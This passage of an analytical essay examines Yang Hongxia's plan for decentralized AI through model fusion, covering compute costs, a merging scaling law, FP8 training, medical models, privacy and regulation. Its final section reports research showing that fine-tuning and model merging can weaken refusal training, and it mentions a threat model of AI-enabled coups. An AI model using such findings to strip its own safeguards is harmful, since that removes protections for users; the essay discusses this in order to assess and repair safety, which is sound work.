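The 160 hours also seem to omit some of the group's own work. The figure comes entirely from 20 hours on eight processors, but the team first had to run every source model on the training examples and store 1.5 terabytes of results. For InfiFPO, they generated 28 answers to each of 150,000 questions, and the reported 58 hours probably cover only the training that followed.

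Yang's plan also requires someone to train the domain models. Pre-training even the group's one-billion-parameter model, *InfiR* (2025), took 5,760 GPU-hours, 36 times as many as fusion. Fusion is a small part of the total computation, so making it even more efficient would save little.

The fusion experiments all used general models or public specialists in code and mathematics as sources, not private models from separate institutions. Yan and colleagues warn that a source should not be much weaker than the pivot, so a hospital's small model might not qualify. InfiFPO offers a partial remedy. Alibaba's mathematics model did badly outside its subject, so the team let the pivot learn from it only on mathematics questions. A pivot could learn medicine from a hospital's model in the same way, but only the topics that the shared training questions cover.

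### The merging scaling law

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, asked how much each additional model contributes when engineers merge parameters directly. They started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, in sizes from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and trained nine specialists at each size: five in branches of mathematics, three in sciences and one in code. They then merged these in different combinations with four methods, producing 10,866 models. The average prediction error closely followed

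L(N, k) = L* + B · N^(−β) + A₀ · N^(−γ) / (k + b),

where N is the number of parameters in the base model and k the number of specialists merged. The other symbols are constants that the team fitted to the measurements. The first two terms form a floor that depends on the size of the model, and the last term is the gap that remains above it.

Gains therefore shrink quickly as specialists are added. If b is close to zero, the gap remaining after merging two specialists is half the gap with one. With five it is a fifth, and with ten a tenth. In the measurements, merging five of the nine specialists produced about 85% of the total improvement, and merging six produced about 90%. Scores on practical tasks leveled off earlier, after about three. The merging method made little difference once k and N were large.

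The team's explanation is that merging with equal weights averages the specialists' changes, and the average of k changes has 1/k the variance of a single change. Close to the base model, the extra error is proportional to that variance, so it also falls as 1/k.

This is awkward for a plan with thousands of models. The floor is the error of a model that has made the average change, so adding specialists brings the merged model closer to that average and does not add up everything they know. With equal weights, a thousand specialists would each contribute a thousandth of what they had learned. Adding specialists also cannot make up for a small base model, since the floor does not depend on their number, k. Merging all nine specialists gave an error of 0.739 at 0.5 billion parameters and 0.430 at 32 billion.

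PolyU presents the law as evidence that decentralized development is a feasible path to more advanced AI. The law supports part of this claim. Merging came close to the results of training one model on all the subjects together, with almost no extra computation, and measurements with one, two and four specialists were enough to predict the rest of the curve. But the main specialists shared a base model and a training recipe, and learned from answers written by the same DeepSeek model. Models built independently by hospitals and factories would differ much more. The law also does not cover distillation or methods that learn a separate weight for each specialist, and these might preserve rare knowledge better.

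### Training in eight bits

Yang's group has also tried to make training each model cheaper. Numbers used in training are usually stored in a 16-bit format called BF16. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025) used the 8-bit format FP8 for much of the training work in *A Comprehensive FP8 Training Recipe for Reasoning-Enhanced Language Models*, a project also known as InfiR2.

Eight bits can represent only 256 values, so the software rescales each block of numbers to fit the available range. The largest number in the version of FP8 that the team used is 448. If the largest in a block is 7, the software multiplies the whole block by 64. A value of 0.9 becomes 57.6, which is rounded to 56, the nearest number FP8 can store, and converting back gives 0.875. To stop such errors from building up, the team kept a master copy of the parameters in 32 bits, along with the running totals that guide each adjustment.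 This is one reason memory use falls by much less than half.

The team continued pre-training two Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, on 160 billion tokens. FP8 shortened training steps by 7% to 22% and cut peak memory by 5% to 14%. The 22% reduction in step time was for texts of 8,000 tokens. At 32,000 tokens, the length the team used in its own pre-training, steps were 7% shorter for the smaller model and 13% shorter for the larger.

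Training with FP8 instead of BF16 hardly reduced the models' quality. After the full course of training, the smaller model scored 18.45 with FP8 and 17.91 with BF16 on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 29.48 with FP8 and 31.94 with BF16. The team compared the formats on the larger model only in fine-tuning.

PolyU's *Novel Co-GenAI significantly reduces costs and democratises AI research* reports savings of over 20% in training time and over 10% in memory, but the savings are that large only in the better cases. The Standard's headline, *PolyU develops new GenAI training method that halves computing time*, greatly overstates the measured savings. Halving computing time is the theoretical limit for FP8.

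### The InfiMed models

The group has gone further in building its own models for medicine than for any other domain. *InfiMed* (2025) described a model for medical images and text that relied on inexpensive fine-tuning. In *InfiMed2*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) added continual pre-training on 55.7 billion tokens of medical e-books (60,433 of them), scientific articles, web pages and some general material. They built two versions from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models and tested them on five sets of medical questions, most of them about images.

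| Model | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 60.19 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 64.71 |
| InfiMed2-4B | 66.73 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 67.43 |
| InfiMed2-27B | 73.72 |
| GPT-5 | 73.94 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 77.15 |

InfiMed2-4B beat a general model more than twice its size, and the 27-billion-parameter version nearly equaled GPT-5, though OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models. These are good results for a university group, but they do not support Yang's claim about small models beating the very largest in a specialist field, since the 4-billion-parameter version scored seven points below GPT-5.

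Continual pre-training explains only a small part of the improvement. At 4 billion parameters, fine-tuning alone scored 63.96. Continual pre-training raised this to 64.80, and reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers raised it to 66.73. At 27 billion, continual pre-training added 1.8 points. At both sizes, training on the full collection gave a slightly lower average than stopping partway. Yang could reply that post-training taught the models to use medical knowledge they already had. InfiMed2 used no private hospital records, so it cannot test her case for using them. It also trained its models centrally, without fusion.

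## Her views on access, risk and regulation, 2025 to 2026

In public, Yang argues for decentralized development mainly on grounds of access. In October 2025, PolyU held a press briefing on her group's cheaper training methods (PolyU, 2025). The Standard's report quotes her calling model training "a game for the rich". She hoped that open-source technology would help people who could not build their own models to do so "at minimum cost".

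### Training a model and using one

Yang's complaint is about who can train models, not who can use them. At the Guangzhou forum where she spoke in September 2026, Jiang Xiaojuan, a former deputy secretary-general of China's State Council, argued that open models already let developers and companies in any country use the newest technology, according to the Phoenix news site 凤凰网. Yang wants more than access to finished models. In describing her project, PolyU objects that organizations renting a model over the internet face delays and security risks and can do little to adapt it. Open models are more flexible, but researchers who receive them finished have no part in pre-training.

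If only companies can afford pre-training, universities and others outside those companies cannot repeat their experiments or test how different data would have changed the results. When Yang joined Hong Kong Polytechnic University in 2024, the university called the cost an "elitist barrier" that keeps research among a select few. Her plan only partly lowers that barrier, because it still starts from large companies' models.

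She extended the argument to countries in July 2026, when she said at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that frontier AI must not remain "a game for tech giants and the wealthy". According to PolyU's *Championing AI equity*, her methods would let developing nations train "sovereign AI models" at home, at less than half the conventional cost, and keep control of their data.

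Halving the cost will not help a country that is short of processors. In *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024), Vili Lehdonvirta, Boxi Wu and Zoe Hawkins mapped where the big cloud companies keep their AI chips. Some countries have chips suited to training, others have only chips better suited to running finished models, and many have none. Yang's approach could help the second group most, because small models can be trained on older and mixed hardware. A country with no chips has to buy them or rent them abroad, and renting abroad means sending out data that a sovereign model should keep in the country.

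Yang also told PolyU that using weaker chips would help Hong Kong to lead in generative AI and support China's own AI hardware industry.

### Co-GenAI and InfiX.ai

Collaborative Generative AI (Co-GenAI) is the university project that pursues these aims. Yang lists a 2025 grant for the project of HK$62.6 million (about US$8 million) from Hong Kong's Research Grants Council. The project's motto is "co-build models, keep data local", and it offers institutions her group's low-cost training software and fusion methods.

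The most developed application is a cancer model. PolyU names Queen Elizabeth Hospital in Hong Kong and Sun Yat-sen University Cancer Center in Guangzhou as partners. One of the model's tasks is to mark the area for radiotherapy to target, which the university expects will cut the time a doctor spends on a case by two thirds. PolyU plans similar work in energy, manufacturing, robotics and construction. Yang also proposes a community platform where developers around the world would build models together, with a blockchain (a shared record that no single member controls) to organize the collaboration and rewards for taking part.

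Yang has a commercial interest in more hospitals and banks training their own models, because they would be potential customers for InfiX.ai, the start-up she founded. It sells a training platform called InfiXspeed and a machine called InfiCube, on which customers can both train and run models. The Star's *Hong Kong PolyU’s top AI expert Yang Hongxia* (2025) quotes the company's promise to make advanced AI "accessible to organisations of all sizes".

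An October 2025 investor briefing from the FII Institute, a Saudi organization that runs investment conferences, valued InfiX.ai at more than US$200 million. The company's backers included the Saudi oil company Aramco, the Chinese battery maker CATL and Baidu Venture. It was seeking over US$80 million more, about ten times the Co-GenAI grant. The briefing put the market at US$100 trillion, close to a year's output of the world economy, on the grounds that every company of any size needs an InfiX.ai model.

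The company also claimed more than US$50 million in research grants from industry and the public sector. Yang gives amounts for awards up to 2025 that total about HK$160 million, or US$21 million. She gives no figure for a computing subsidy from Cyberport, a government-owned technology park, which may explain part of the difference. More than half of the HK$160 million comes from a government scheme for turning university research into products, so the public project and the company are hard to separate.

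None of this makes her argument wrong, but it is a reason to test the savings independently. Yang writes on her own page, "We are building the system that builds all models." A company that supplied such a system to thousands of institutions would have a great deal of influence over them, so control could also become concentrated again. Open-sourcing the training software, as she has promised, would limit that influence if institutions could run it without the company's help. Yang seems comfortable with large AI companies. PolyU lists an October 2026 interview in the newspaper Headline Daily whose headline reports her belief that Hong Kong can produce a "giant" AI company.

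### What she has said about risk

Yang has warned most vividly about dependence on a few companies. In her September 2026 speech, she said it would be "extremely terrifying" if a handful of them held the data of every business and individual, and she urged listeners not to think of sovereign AI as remote from their own lives. 凤凰网 does not report what harm she had in mind. The technology site 快科技 mentions leaks, data abuse and algorithmic price discrimination in its account of the speech, *香港理工建议警惕数据垄断风险* (2026), but does not attribute these examples to her.

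She discussed medicine in a January 2026 interview with Croucher News, published by a Hong Kong science foundation. PolyU's summary of the interview says that local training reduces the false answers common in general models, that local machines respond within milliseconds, and that patient data remain "completely private". The summary gives no measurements for the claim about false answers. Gekhman and colleagues saw more false answers after teaching a model new facts, which is a reason for caution.

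"The final decision-maker is still the doctor," Yang said in the same interview. This works as a safeguard only if doctors notice when the software is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 breast scans, each with a rating that supposedly came from an AI system, and made some of the ratings wrong on purpose. Very experienced radiologists judged 82% of scans correctly when the rating was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced ones, the figures were 80% and 20%. Errors may be easier to catch in radiotherapy, since a doctor can see the proposed outline on the scan and redraw it. But doctors would have little time to check the outlines if their hospital took the full two-thirds saving in time.

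PolyU reports that Yang favors "smart regulation" that promotes responsible use without stifling technology. This wording is the university's paraphrase and does not refer to any particular rule. Her opinion may have some influence in Hong Kong, where she is a director of the government's new AI research institute and sits on a committee on AI and industrial strategy.

Four days before the Guangzhou forum, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, published an open letter asking the industry to slow the development of frontier models. 凤凰网 opened its preview of the forum with the letter. Its reports of Yang's speech include no comment from her on that proposal, on criminal misuse of AI or on loss of human control. The reports are short and her speech was on another subject, so they don't show what she thinks about these issues.

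She is clearer about her ambitions for the technology. In the speech, she said that fusing thousands of domain models could produce one that beats the best centralized models in all of those domains, and that decentralization might lead to artificial general intelligence, 凤凰网 reports. Any risk assessment therefore has to cover a very capable combined model as well as the small ones that go into it.

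### What stays private in the hospital

In Yang's example, a hospital trains models on its own clinical records and then combines what they have learned, for instance in oncology and cardiology. Keeping the records in the hospital protects them, because the hospital doesn't have to trust an outside company's staff, security and future owners.

A trained model can contain pieces of its training data. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Nicholas Carlini, Florian Tramèr and colleagues recovered hundreds of passages word for word from OpenAI's GPT-2, including people's names and telephone numbers. Carlini and others later found, in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), that larger models memorize more and that models memorize repeated passages most. The first finding favors Yang's small models, but the second is a problem for hospitals,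 because doctors copy old notes into new ones. Jackson Steinkamp and colleagues (2022) found that about half the text in one American health system's records duplicated earlier text about the same patient.

It remains uncertain how serious the risk is for medical models. In *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?* (2021), Eric Lehman, Sarthak Jain and colleagues tried simple methods of extracting sensitive data from a small language model trained on hospital notes and recovered little of value. They warned that better methods might succeed.

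The exposure depends on what the hospital shares. If it keeps the model on its own machines for its own staff, outsiders have little to examine. If it contributes the model to be merged with others, it hands over every parameter. Distillation falls in between because the hospital can keep the parameters and release only the model's outputs on an agreed set of questions. "Completely private" is closest to true for a hospital that trains a model and never combines it with anyone else's.

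A stronger guarantee exists, called differential privacy. Suppose that D and D′ are two collections of records that differ only in one patient, and that M is the training procedure, which involves some randomness. The procedure is differentially private if, for every set S of possible resulting models,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ,

where ε and δ are small numbers. With ε = 0.1 and a negligible δ, a result that had a 10% chance without the patient's records has at most about an 11% chance with them, so anyone who studies the model learns almost nothing about that patient. Engineers achieve this by limiting how far one patient's records can move the parameters and then adding random noise.

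Noise makes the model less accurate, and Eugene Bagdasaryan, Omid Poursaeed and Vitaly Shmatikov showed in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019) that accuracy falls most for groups with few examples. This is a problem for Yang's argument, because rare cases are among the most valuable parts of a hospital's private records.

A method from Nicolas Papernot, Martín Abadi and colleagues (2016) fits her plan rather well. They trained many "teacher" models on separate sets of private data, had them vote on the answers to public questions, added noise to the vote counts, and trained a new model on the winning answers. If each patient appears in only one hospital's records, one patient can change only one vote. If a hundred hospitals voted 80 to 20 for a diagnosis, enough noise to hide one vote would rarely change the result, but with three hospitals it often would.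 On images of handwritten digits, 250 teachers produced a model that was 98% accurate, compared with 99.2% without privacy protection.

The thousands of participants Yang hopes for would therefore help with privacy. But voting works best when there are few possible answers, and a patient treated in both oncology and cardiology would influence two votes. In its accounts of the medical work, PolyU bases the promise of privacy on keeping data local and mentions neither voting nor added noise.

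### Rules built around a few large developers

Other researchers have asked how decentralization would affect AI regulation. Governments have focused on large training runs partly because these runs are easy to find. Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues explain in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that advanced chips are countable, bulky in the quantities these runs need, and made by very few companies. A regulator can identify the organizations that own enough chips for such a run and hold those organizations responsible.

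Jakub Kryś, Yashvardhan Sharma and Janet Egan examined how this could fail in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025). They distinguish a single developer spreading one training run over several data centers from a community of volunteers pooling their machines. Either could make training harder to detect, and a community run would also be harder to shut down. The paper is about training one model jointly rather than fusing many, but fusion poses a similar problem for a rule based on computation.

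The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A thousand domain models of 7 billion parameters, each trained further on 100 billion tokens, would together use less than half of that. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission said that a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. InfiFusion's modification of Phi-4 used far less than that share.

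So a fused model might become considerably more capable without any new party becoming responsible for it under these rules. If it gave dangerous medical advice, the fault might lie with the company that trained the base model, a hospital whose records contained errors, or the group that fused the models. The fault would also be harder to correct, because a thousand hospitals with their own copies would each have to install the repair, whereas a company that runs one model centrally can repair it for everyone overnight.

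Defenders of decentralization reply that a few powerful developers are themselves a danger. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a small group with exclusive access to very advanced AI could use it to seize power without the cooperation of soldiers and officials. They recommend sharing access to it among several institutions. This fear is much graver than the one Yang has expressed about data, but it supports her broad conclusion. Her plan would help only if the combined models came close to the strongest centralized ones, because a country with a good cancer model would still be vulnerable to whoever controlled a far more capable general system.

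Regulators also have tools that do not depend on the size of a training run. They already assess medical software by its intended use, and a hospital remains responsible for the treatment it gives. Such rules would cover most of what Yang proposes for medicine and finance, but they are less suited to a general model that anyone can download and use for any purpose. Kryś and colleagues count privacy and a wider spread of power among the possible benefits of decentralization. They add that controls on chip exports would remain partly effective. Those controls would matter less for Yang's small models, which she designs to run on weaker hardware.

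### Whether fusion preserves safety training

Developers train most public models to refuse dangerous requests, but this training is fairly easy to damage by accident. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Xiangyu Qi, Yi Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta on a standard set of ordinary instructions. The share of harmful requests it answered rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. A hospital that trains a model on its records could weaken the model's refusals in the same way without noticing.

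Hasan Hammoud, Umberto Michieli and colleagues found in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment* (2024) that common methods of merging models pass on unsafe behavior along with expertise, so one poorly trained model can make the merged model less safe. They reduced the effect by including safety examples in the data used to choose how much weight to give each model.

*SafeMERGE* (2025), by Aladin Djuhera, Swanand Kadhe and colleagues, describes a way to make a single fine-tuned model safer. The method checks each layer for signs that fine-tuning has moved it away from safe behavior and blends only the affected layers with those of a safer model. In tests on models fine-tuned for school mathematics and medical research questions, it reduced harmful answers with little or no loss of skill. The two models must have the same shape, so a hospital could use the method to repair its model before fusion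 but not to combine models of different designs.

Distillation raises a different difficulty, because the pivot model cannot learn what to answer, and therefore which requests to refuse, from InfiFusion's comparison of sorted probabilities. The fused model's refusals would depend mainly on the pivot's earlier training and on whether the shared examples included refusals. The group's 11 benchmarks measure general skills, so a model could score well on all of them after losing much of its safety training.

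Fusion provides a convenient point for safety checks because, however many institutions contribute, one group has to assemble the final model. That group can test whether the model refuses harmful requests and add safety training before releasing it. A regulator could make the group responsible for doing so, but the rule would be hard to enforce once the component models and fusion software were public, because anyone with a few hundred GPU-hours could assemble their own version. The shared record that Yang proposes for her community platform could help trace faults to their source if it kept every version of each contributed model and its test results.
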